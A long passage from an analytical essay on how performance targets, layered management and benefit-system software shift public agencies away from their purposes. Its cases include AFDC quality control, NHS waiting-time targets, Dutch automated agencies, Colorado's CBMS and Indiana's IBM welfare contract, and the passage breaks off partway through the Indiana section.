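Suppose an official works 40 hours a week. If she spends two hours on each case, she decides 20 and gets 95 per cent right. If she spends one hour, she decides 40 and gets 70 per cent right. A right decision is worth 1 point to the public, and a wrong one is worth minus 3.

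| | Careful week | Hasty week |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 20 | 40 |
| Right decisions | 19 | 28 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 | 12 |
| Net value | 19 − 3 = 16 | 28 − 36 = −8 |

The measured output doubles, while the net value falls from 16 to minus 8. A bonus for each decided case would pay her twice as much for the week in which her work does harm.

This result depends on how many points are subtracted for a wrong decision. If it were only half a point, the hasty week would score 22 and the careful one 18.5, and the official should hurry. The two weeks score the same when a wrong decision subtracts about 0.8 points. An agency that sends out free recycling bins might reasonably accept more mistakes than one that decides who gets food aid.

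Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formally modeled this kind of problem in 1991. An employer wants a worker to perform two tasks but can measure only one. The worker finds effort burdensome and chooses how much to put into each task. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for every measured unit of the first task. The bonus makes only the first task more attractive, so if both tasks draw on the same limited time and energy, a larger bonus moves effort from the second task to the first.

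The employer can anticipate this and choose a smaller bonus. In the model, the best bonus per unit is:

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of extra work on the other. The term r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measured result. The denominator reflects an older lesson, that large bonuses are a bad idea if results depend heavily on luck, because workers dislike risking their pay.

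The subtraction in the numerator is new. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. In an extreme case, an hour on either task tires the worker equally, she is willing to do some work for a salary alone, and the employer gets nothing of value unless she does both tasks. The best bonus is then zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. Better measurement of speed would not help the official's employer, because it still could not measure accuracy.

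The model also suggests that agencies could avoid the problem by designing jobs differently. An agency could pay one person per document scanned and another a fixed salary to judge claims, so that the person paid per item would have no careful work to neglect.

Nobody in the model lies about results, so it does not fully explain Campbell's examples. It includes professional pride only as a general willingness to work without a bonus. Few public officials are paid per case, but promotion, praise and the threat of dismissal can have the same effect as a bonus, and an official's hours are limited whatever her motives.

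### What several levels do to an instruction

The discussion so far has covered one employer and one worker. In a large agency, an instruction passes through several levels of management before it reaches the person who carries it out. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), asked how much of the original instruction reached that person.

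Each manager has to interpret a general order to turn it into more specific ones, and tends to do so in a way that suits their own aims and understanding. Superiors have too little time to check everything their subordinates do. Downs called the gradual loss of what the top intended *leakage of authority*. If each level passes on 90 per cent of what it receives, about 59 per cent remains after five levels (0.9⁵) and about 48 per cent after seven.

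Reports also lose accuracy on the way up, since subordinates prefer to pass on news that makes them look good. If they lose as much as the instructions did on the way down, the combined figure for five levels is about 35 per cent. Leaders may then fail to notice that the agency has departed from their intentions. Tullock thought that the lower officials of such an agency largely do as they please once it exceeds a certain size, whatever the organisation chart shows.

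The arithmetic is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the 90 per cent, and intentions are not lost at a steady rate. One manager may correct another's distortion, or a local official may understand the purpose better than the minister does. The losses add up most reliably if everyone has a reason to distort the instruction in the same direction, for instance because every level answers for the same target.

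Leaders adopt measures partly in response to control loss. Downs listed several ways for them to protect information from distortion, such as using more than one channel, bypassing intermediate levels, and requiring reports in a fixed, preferably numerical form that is hard to embellish. An instruction like "Decide within 20 days" can pass through five levels unchanged, but an explanation of why sick people need a prompt decision, and when they would be better off waiting, probably cannot. So when leaders use these methods to keep control of a large agency, they also favour whatever is easy to count, and staff at the bottom may receive the target without the reasons for it.

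### Welfare offices and the mistakes that cost money

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American programme of cash assistance for poor families. The federal government paid over half the cost of the benefits, and states ran the programme, some of them through their counties. In the early 1970s the federal government tried to control how states and counties ran it with a system called *quality control*. *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the system in detail.

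Every month each state drew a random sample of the cases it had accepted and another of the cases it had rejected or closed. State reviewers contacted recipients and their sources of income to check for errors. Federal reviewers rechecked part of the sample and combined the findings into a *payment error rate*, the share of benefit money that went to ineligible families or exceeded what eligible families should have received. If the rate was above a threshold, the federal government could withhold money from the state.

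Payment errors were a real problem. In the first results, from 1973, about 10 per cent of families on the programme were ineligible and 23 per cent received too much, according to an earlier GAO report. The federal government set limits of 3 per cent for ineligible cases and 5 per cent for overpaid ones. Maryland challenged them in court and won in 1976, because the government had chosen the figures arbitrarily. Rules issued in 1980 required states to cut the payment error rate to 4 per cent by the end of the 1983 fiscal year.

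The penalties applied only when states paid families too much or paid families who didn't qualify. States also had to estimate how often they underpaid families or wrongly rejected them, but according to GAO these estimates did not affect the money withheld. Suppose an office has 100 doubtful applications and 80 of the families qualify. If it pays everyone, it makes 20 wrong payments and the state may lose federal money, but if it refuses everyone, it makes 80 wrong refusals and its payment error rate is zero. Kerr's insurance company, by contrast, received complaints about underpayment but none about overpayment, and its staff erred toward overpaying.

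The rules on paperwork added to the pressure. A file that lacked evidence of certain eligibility requirements contained a "technical" error, and in AFDC such errors counted towards the penalty. States objected that a missing document did not directly affect how much a family should receive. The federal government held that the law made these requirements conditions of eligibility. A caseworker could protect the state's error rate by asking for more documents and closing the case if they did not arrive. Pressure for timely decisions later gave staff in Indiana's automated benefit offices a similar reason to close files.

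According to GAO, error rates had fallen by nearly half by 1984 in AFDC and in two other programmes with similar systems, Medicaid and Food Stamps. The AFDC rate was then 6 per cent, which cost state and federal governments about 863 million dollars, according to HHS OIG, the inspectorate of the federal health department. That was still above the 4 per cent target, but a government that wants to spend public money lawfully has reason to call it an improvement.

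The figures are less reliable than they look, though. According to the GAO report from the 1970s, the federal department overstated its progress up to 1976, since changes in administrative practice had reduced errors without necessarily reducing welfare payments. A 1980 GAO review reports that some states verified a family's circumstances thoroughly while others relied heavily on what recipients told them. A state that checked less could therefore find fewer errors. Reviewers also recorded only one cause per case, even when there were several, which made the results less useful for finding out what had gone wrong.

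In a 1983 article, Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued that quality control worked as an administrative strategy for restricting welfare. It rewarded offices for demanding proof and gave them little reason to worry about eligible families who could not supply it, though the system appeared to be a neutral effort to reduce mistakes. Welfare could thus become harder to get without any legislature voting for the change, which closely matches the definition of institutional drift.

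The number of families who lost out is much harder to establish. *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, by the anthropologist Anna Lou Dehavenon, described increasingly frequent "churning" in New York City, in which the city closed cases for administrative reasons and later reopened them, and named quality control among the causes. NCLEJ, a legal advocacy organisation for poor people and a party to the dispute, told the National Academy of Sciences that unbalanced quality control led to procedures that denied AFDC to an estimated one million eligible families a year. A reopened case suggests that the family qualified, but closures can have several causes, and testing whether quality control was responsible would also require the number of wrongful closures before the penalties began.

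On the four questions from the invented office, the evidence from AFDC is clear about purpose and reward, good about conduct, and weak about whether the gap widened. The case for drift is strong if the purpose was to support every eligible family. If the lawful use of public money came first, quality control brought the programme closer to its purpose. But Congress had made families eligible for help as well as setting conditions for it, so an agency that ignored wrongful refusals was carrying out only part of the law.

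The lopsided penalty was a choice, because the government already had information about wrongful refusals but attached no consequences to it. The states calculated error rates for underpayments and wrongful refusals, and GAO discussed a new incentive system for all three programmes that would use those rates. The National Research Council's *From Quality Control to Quality Improvement in AFDC and Medicaid* (1988) was part of the same reform effort, and NCLEJ reports that the Academy recommended major changes.

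### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS), which provides tax-funded health care in the United Kingdom, had struggled with long waiting lists for forty years. From 2001 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organisation in England. Failure on a small number of key targets counted heavily, and managers of poor performers risked public shame and dismissal. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this regime and calls it "targets and terror".

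The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

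Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had much the same health service as England but no star ratings. At the end of March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland 10 per cent of those on the waiting list had waited that long, in Wales 16 per cent and in Northern Ireland 22 per cent. Waits in these three countries had not generally improved. This makes it hard to attribute the English improvement to something that affected the whole United Kingdom, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because other policies also differed between the four countries.

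Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of ambulances arriving in each minute should decline unevenly as response times lengthen, but the altered records showed an unnaturally large number arriving just under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied between services, from less than 10 per cent to more than 50. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

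Other hospitals reported accurate figures but met the target in ways that defeated its purpose. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident it could see them within four hours, which prevented those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients they admitted. To meet it, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

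Judging by patient surveys, waits in emergency departments probably did get shorter, but by less than the government claimed. In the 2002–03 survey, 69 per cent of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and in 2004–05, 77 per cent did. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that would explain the rise only if it affected the two surveys differently.

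Bevan and Hood are more cautious, concluding that nobody knows how far the reported gains were genuine or how far losses in unmeasured work offset them. A ministry that sees a hospital meet its target cannot tell whether all is well, whether other patients have received worse care as a result, whether the hospital has met the target but defeated its purpose, or whether somebody has altered the data. Finding out would have required regular audits of the figures, which did not exist. Bevan and Hood suggest, as a suspicious reading, that central government preferred not to look because it also wanted to report success. If so, the ministry was poorly placed to judge whether its targets worked.

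Bevan and Hood also consider what kind of people work in the service. Some are so devoted to it that they report their own failures, and others try honestly but do not advertise their mistakes. A third group shares the government's aims but will manipulate the figures given reason and opportunity. They fear that honest managers join this group once they see colleagues gain from gaming and are themselves punished for accurate figures. Between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their targets, depending on the study, and the government could not identify this minority from the ratings.

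Shorter waits were part of the health service's purpose, and on that measure it moved closer to its purpose, so calling the case institutional drift would go too far. The evidence of goal displacement is much stronger, at least in the hospitals that treated the four-hour figure as more important than patients in ambulances. The journalist Nicholas Timmins has "no doubt" that the approach focused managers on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily"; LSE, Bevan's university, quotes him in an account of Bevan's work. Timmins can be right even if the focus on waiting times harmed patients elsewhere.

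### Why agencies count anyway

Doubts about measuring public services predate these studies. *Holding Accountability to Account* recounts that Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed measures of police work, education, libraries and other city services in 1938 and found most of them inappropriate. The services had several purposes that were hard to define and harder to weigh against each other. No one could tell, either, whether a city did badly because of incompetent officials or difficult conditions.

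These are good reasons to distrust a ranking of cities, but weaker reasons to stop collecting figures. An agency that keeps no figures still favours some tasks over others, and outsiders are less likely to notice. The English targets followed decades of long waits under arrangements that gave doctors and managers more freedom. Bevan and Hood find that the main alternatives, including direct orders from the centre and grants for particular activities, also have well-known problems.

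Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician working for the later public inquiry found that routine monitoring of deaths in general practice could have identified him in 1988. Nobody was doing such monitoring, and the star ratings would not have caught him because they did not cover his patients' deaths.

Goodhart's law applies even here. The old records gave a reliable signal because Shipman did not expect anyone to use them for monitoring. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. They therefore want monitoring to be partly unpredictable, with random checks and visits by inspectors who talk to staff, and they also recommend independent audits of the data. None of this would remove gaming, but a manager who does not know which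 week or which figure inspectors will check has less to gain from preparing.

An English eye department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result (probably an underestimate). The harm came to light because staff filled in clinical incident forms for all patients, whether or not a target covered them. The case is perhaps the best argument for measurement, since those forms recorded harm that the target missed.

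## 1980 to 2019: how computers moved decisions from officials to system designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky looked at how officials use the freedom that targets and layers of management leave them. He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public face to face and have more cases than they can handle properly. They cope by sorting people into types, letting some wait, keeping quiet about help that nobody asks for, and favouring cases that are likely to turn out well. In Lipsky's view, these routines are the policy that citizens actually get, whatever the legislature wrote.

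Merton's official was too attached to the rules, whereas Lipsky's may care a great deal about the purpose and still depart from it for lack of time. In the invented benefit office, officials with 300 incomplete files and no time to phone anyone might keep refusing them early even if the ministry dropped its target. Supervisors cannot watch every conversation, so much of the policy that results has no author who could be asked to defend it.

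### Two Dutch agencies lose their case managers

Computers seemed able to remove this kind of discretion. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed the change in two Dutch agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines.

Officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. But the officials also knew their students, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on.

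The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required a standard assessment. That assessment required the same information from every applicant, so each automated step forced the agency to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in application forms replaced the officials who had assessed them. From then on a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered the data themselves.

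Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor and then a judge looked at the circumstances. A new law that year replaced this process with a fixed fine under administrative law. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and a central collection agency's computers send out the fine. Drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law ended that. At first the agency printed no telephone number on its notices because it thought the public should not be able to reach it.

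Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage, in which officials work through a screen that structures or proposes their decisions, a *screen-level bureaucracy*.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of computers | Storing data | Assessing cases | Carrying out and controlling the whole process |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
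| Staff the agency depends on | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for officials |

Bovens and Zouridis did not expect every agency to change in this way. The change is easiest where the law has an if/then form, where thousands of cases look alike, and where one central organisation handles them all. It also requires lawyers, designers and cost-conscious managers who want it. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change too.

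Neither agency clearly drifted from its purpose. Parliament passed the laws of 1986 and 1990, so the new rules were public. But Bovens and Zouridis report that politicians approved successive statutes and computer budgets without ever explicitly debating whether they wanted this kind of agency. The student grants agency comes closer to goal displacement. By the mid-1990s, its own managers thought it had come to concentrate wholly on processing forms at the expense of the students, who were complaining in large numbers.

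### The claim that computers had nearly perfected the law

Bovens and Zouridis had good reasons to write that computing had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law. A program's decision does not depend on whether an applicant came by car, and girls and boys get the same grant if the law entitles them to it. Coded instructions also reach every case unchanged, without the loss of control that Tullock and Downs expected between one level of management and the next. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply coded legal rules) fully supported those decisions.

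The same research found most errors where the system supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis mention this in a note and suggest that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three types for the rule of law. This matters because many agencies have stayed at that stage.

"Perfected" is also accurate only if the code matches the law. Designers have to choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to connect, which is why Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new street-level bureaucrats. In their study of student grants, the administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, but it could do so only because a case reached it. Even when the code matches the law, a program that ignores everything outside its data fields treats unlike cases alike, which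 Bovens and Zouridis consider another form of arbitrariness.

They propose remedies for both problems. Parliament should see in advance how a new rule will be translated into software and which policy choices that involves, and an audit office or special supervisor should inspect the systems afterwards. To reduce rigidity, they recommend hardship clauses (provisions that let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust), panels of users, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at a case on request. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees online, so that citizens can check a result and challenge it in court.

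A hardship clause helps only people who know they may object, and the agency needs staff with enough time and authority to act on their objections. Publishing the decision trees does not require anyone to examine them. The advance review by parliament is stronger in this respect, because it gives a particular body a chance to ask questions while changes are still easy to make.

### Longer chains and older code

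*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) revisited the argument using two more Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of decisions on child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. At the Tax and Customs Administration, which was later at the centre of the Dutch childcare benefit affair, computers decided about 90 per cent of 11 million tax returns a year. The basic claim made in 2002 had held up well for agencies of this type.

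Data had begun to travel further. When parents register a birth, the municipality's records go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares a child benefit application for the parents to check. The bank sends its decision to another body, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. Income data follow a similar route from employers' payroll software to the tax authority and then to every agency that needs them. An employer's mistake can therefore affect a decision by officials who have never heard of the employer.

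Agencies expect citizens to spot such mistakes, but Zouridis and colleagues found that the procedure for correcting data did not always work. Courts and officials often correct a wrong decision retroactively, which many of the computer systems could not easily do. If staff withdrew a decision they had recorded as a two-digit code, they could not delete the code and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

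The follow-up also undermines one of the original safeguards, the proposal to publish decision trees, which works only if someone can extract them from the software. In both cases the programs had grown over many years under a modern-looking surface, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

In the 2002 article, the people with discretion were the designers of large systems. Several projects to build such systems failed expensively, and the Dutch parliament held an inquiry. The traffic fines agency then housed a small group of developers in a separate building and let them propose their own improvements. Agencies had also begun to use data analysts, who influence which tax returns a person will check by looking for patterns in past cases. Managers and ministers still have to approve what both groups suggest, so formal authority has not moved.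 But Zouridis and colleagues thought the developers' freedom had grown since 2000, and they knew of no systematic study of whether democratic checks on developers had become tighter.

### How a line of code makes policy

Suppose the statute for a benefit requires a "recent" payslip. An official can accept one that is 33 days old, but a programmer has to set a limit in days. If 40 of 1,000 applicants send payslips between 31 and 35 days old, all 40 are refused under a 30-day limit and paid under a 35-day limit. Both limits are fair readings of "recent", so the programmer, or whoever the programmer asks, makes policy for those 40 people by choosing one.

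*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) explains why American law has trouble with this. An agency that decides one person's case must often give that person notice and a hearing. When it makes a general rule, nobody gets an individual hearing, but the public can usually comment first. The 30-day limit is a general rule, but applicants encounter it only when they are refused. They had no chance to comment on it, and at a hearing they may not be able to find out that it exists.

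Programmers can also leave things out. The American food stamp programme limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and skip the exceptions. A legal scholar she cites pointed out that tired officials might do the same. But a program that lacks an exception will never apply it, while a caseworker who has forgotten one can still remember it when someone who qualifies comes in.

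Sometimes a system's menu omits an option that the law provides. Florida law allowed relatives who were bringing up a child to apply for cash assistance on the child's behalf. In 2005 the state's online form, the only way to apply, did not offer them that option, and caseworkers could not get around it. The state agreed to change the form after a lawsuit. Until then these relatives were worse off than people whom an official turned down, because they could not apply and so had no refusal to appeal.

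Software can also influence the law itself. Citron reports that a legal services worker in Massachusetts said IT specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate, though one person's comment is weak evidence about a whole state. Zouridis and colleagues describe Dutch legislation that was changed to fit the definitions in the databases. Common definitions have real advantages, but when laws or policies are chosen to suit software, goal displacement can begin before the agency has handled a single case, because what is convenient to computerize helps determine the agency's goals.

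### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In September 2004 Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which handled food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state had tested it in a few counties for 20 days. State programmers wrote the benefit rules into tables, and the company EDS built the software that applied them. According to Citron, the tables contained more than 900 incorrect rules between launch and April 2007. She relied largely on the state's records of its corrections, which cannot include errors nobody had noticed.

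One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system wrongly stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems and refused to count telephone bills as a household expense. Other mistakes favored claimants, such as giving food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify. A bias against claimants would not explain both kinds of mistake. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that erroneous rules in American benefit systems of that period came about "more often by mistake or inattention".

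The scale of the errors is harder to establish. A state audit in 2006 found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. A newspaper put the error rate for food stamps at about 2.9 per cent before the launch and 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. These figures evidently measure different things, and an error in a file need not change what a family receives. Citron also writes of hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, which is plausible but not a count. She cites a report of up to 11,000 errors a month, a rate that would produce roughly 350,000 over the whole period. Reaching even 200,000 would require an average of just over 6,000 a month.

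Colorado is unusual in having a figure from before the change, although it comes from one newspaper. The gap between purpose and conduct did widen, but it appears to have done so when the state switched the system on, which looks more like a bad launch than institutional drift. Nothing suggests that staff had come to value the procedure for its own sake. The case shows very well how policy can change without anyone wanting it to, since no legislator or manager had decided to refuse cancer patients. But the incorrect rule stayed in place for about two years after newspapers reported the problem, and inattention is a less convincing excuse for that delay.

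The Colorado system was officially decision support, because county workers reviewed its results and issued the final decisions. Citron thinks the workers did little to stop errors, which she blames on automation bias, and she concludes that such a system differs little in practice from a fully automated one. The Colorado evidence does not quite establish her conclusion. Workers often knew that the computer was wrong and typed in fictitious data to get the right result, and officials had published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. These workers lacked a usable override, rather than trusting the computer too much.

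They also could not easily find out which rule had caused a refusal. Citron imagines a woman of sixty who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which may entitle her to more food stamps, but CBMS classifies her as not homeless. The worker may have recorded the stay wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives. CBMS also included a question about whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", which had no basis in federal or state policy, and her answer may have counted against her. Neither she nor the worker could tell what had gone wrong, because CBMS kept no *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step. One real family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months.

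Citron would require agencies to keep audit trails, publish the source code of most systems, and make hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. She would also keep software out of decisions that call for judgement, such as whether somebody's circumstances are exceptional. The audit trail is probably the most useful of these proposals, because without one even a sceptical hearing officer has no record of how the computer reached its decision.

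Replacing a bad system is slow and expensive. Colorado still used CBMS in 2025. Deloitte has maintained and updated the software since 2018. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a paper from the anti-poverty group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, puts the state's payments to the company at 30 to 50 million dollars a year. *Colorado Seizes the Moment to Rebuild a People-Centered Benefits System* (2026), from the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, reports that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. A 2026 measure of the Colorado General Assembly calls for replacing the technology, which went live more than twenty years earlier, with separate modules that are built on published standards and whose direction the state controls.

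### One programmer or a hundred officials

Officials also misread rules, so a fair comparison gives them and programmers the same chance of error. Suppose 100 officials share 10,000 cases a year equally, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a rule that decides every case. About ten of them will misread it, and about 1,000 decisions a year will be wrong. If a programmer with the same chance of error writes the rule into software that decides all 10,000 cases, there is a 10 per cent chance that every decision will be wrong and otherwise none will be, so the average is still 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

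The officials' mistakes are easier to find than the software's. If an auditor sends the same test file to ten officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will disagree with the rest (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Applicants who compare letters may notice too. The software will return the same answer ten times whether it is right or wrong, so the auditor has to know the correct answer to catch a mistake.

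If disagreement exposes the officials' mistakes after three months, they will have made about 250 wrong decisions by then. A mistake in the software that lasts two years, as the rule on cancer patients did, produces 20,000. The software had only a 10 per cent chance of containing such a mistake, so the average is 2,000 wrong decisions, eight times the officials' figure, although both began with the same chance of error.

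Having someone who knows the law check the code before launch can reverse this result. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a wrong rule falls to 1 per cent and the two-year average falls to 200, which is better than the officials managed. The agency also pays for one review instead of retraining a hundred people. According to Citron, EDS did not test the Colorado system for mistakes in policy.

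Real offices differ from the example in two ways, with opposite effects. First, officials who all attended the same bad training course do not err independently, and they can be as uniformly wrong as any program. Second, a benefit system contains many rules. With 1,000 rules and a 10 per cent chance of error in each, about 100 will be wrong, and the chance that the software gets every rule right is practically zero. Citron suspects that less dramatic failures than Colorado's are more dangerous, because fewer people look for the cause.

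### Four barriers to finding someone who answers

People can find the wrong rule and still not know who has to answer for it. In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022).

The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens found in public agencies generally. Nissenbaum illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. The software had faults, the manufacturer had removed mechanical safety locks found on earlier models, the error messages meant little to operators, and the company was slow to believe the hospitals. All of these contributed, and each involved more than one person. In Colorado, state programmers, a contractor, two state departments and the counties all had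 a part.

Another barrier is that people expect software to contain errors, so a harmful one can pass for bad luck. Nissenbaum accepted that some bugs are unavoidable, but she worried that this excuse also covers errors that ordinary care would have prevented. A launch after 20 days of trials surely raises the question of whether its errors were preventable.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat. A caseworker who says that the system has refused an application may have no power to change the decision, but the applicant still does not learn who chose the rule. Finally, companies claim ownership of their software while their contracts disclaim liability for what it does. Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care for software and *strict liability* for its producers, under which a victim can claim compensation without proving negligence.

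Bovens noted that an oversight body can hold a whole organisation liable even when nobody can divide the blame. This happened to some extent in Colorado, where the federal government claimed back overpaid food stamps and an appeals board set the amount at about 10.9 million dollars. Claimants whose benefits the system had delayed, cut or stopped had to bring a class action, which was still going on when Citron wrote. As with the penalties for errors in AFDC, the federal government could recover overpayments more easily than families could get redress for a wrongful refusal.

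### Whether front-line officials really lose their discretion

Bovens and Zouridis expected front-line discretion to disappear from large decision-making agencies. In a 2015 review, *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Aurélien Buffat called this the curtailment thesis and contrasted it with an enablement thesis. According to the enablement thesis, technology also gives officials and citizens new resources, such as quicker access to information, and managers still cannot see everything that happens in an encounter. On this view, a system's effect on discretion depends on the task, the organisation and the people who use it. Buffat treated technology as one influence among several and thought there were too few studies to settle the matter.

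The studies that Zouridis and colleagues review offer some support both for the view that computers reduce officials' discretion and for the view that it survives. Research from 2004 on Dutch inspectorates found that information technology reduced inspectors' leeway, but that inspectors acted strategically to keep some of it. In 2007 Jorna and Wagenaar found that officials in system-level agencies still interpreted rules and made choices, but that this discretion had become harder to see because reports and work instructions had replaced personal contact with managers. If Jorna and Wagenaar are right, managers who can no longer see officials' discretion may wrongly believe that a system has removed it.

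Noortje de Boer and Nadine Raaphorst tested the two theses with a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors. Inspectors who described their work as more automated tended to report less discretion, which supports the curtailment thesis. The survey is much larger than the case studies, but it measures how free inspectors feel, which may differ from how freely they act. It also compares inspectors at a single point in time, so the same pattern would appear if agencies had automated work that already left little room for judgement.

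Inspectors are also a hard test for a theory about grants and fines, because somebody still has to visit the restaurant or the farm. In the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, most of the case managers had gone. A survey of current staff can't measure the discretion that disappeared with those jobs, and the few officials who remain to hear objections may still have plenty of discretion. Computers can therefore curtail discretion in an agency as a whole while enabling the officials who still work there.

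County workers in Colorado kept enough control over the input to get some families the benefits they were due, much as Crozier's French public servants kept a service running by departing from the regulations. But the Colorado workers did it by entering false information, so their workarounds fit neither thesis neatly. Anyone who later used those files to audit the agency, or to train a model on its past decisions, would be relying partly on data that staff had invented to get past the software.

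## 2006 to 2018: automated benefit offices in Indiana, Michigan and Arkansas

While Colorado was still correcting the rules in its benefit software, Indiana set out to stop assigning caseworkers to families. Governor Mitch Daniels called the state's welfare system the worst in America and complained of errors, fraud and very poor service. His officials chose a model that Texas had tried, in which people apply online or by telephone and a central operation processes their files. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. In the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Justice David (2016) lists the aims, which included accurate and timely decisions, better access for clients, less fraud, lower administrative costs and more recipients in work.

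The governor had some grounds for complaint. In one case, a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church defrauded the state of $62,000. But in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) point out that Indiana's error rates for food assistance in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. Indiana also had a warning from Texas, which had hired Accenture to computerise decisions on children's health insurance. Texas cancelled that contract in 2007, after a rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. Indiana began its own rollout that October.

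### From a caseworker to a queue

Under the old system, a caseworker had a list of families, met them face to face and guided them through the whole application. The new system split the work into tasks and put them in a computerised queue. Applicants who phoned spoke to a different operator each time. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, which soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered.

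State officials still decided who was eligible, so the decisions were not strictly automated, but software organised the work and families lost the caseworker who knew their file. A caseworker might have recognised a forgotten signature as an oversight, but call centre staff often treated mistakes as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters that followed did not say what the mistake was. Because the new offices were supposed to be paperless, recipients also had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and one missing document could be enough for the state to refuse benefits.

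Wu and Meyer report that about 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. They also describe a woman with terminal cancer who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital. She lost her benefits even though she had rung the call centre to explain. Her story comes from the state's later court case against IBM, in which the state had a strong incentive to present the worst examples.

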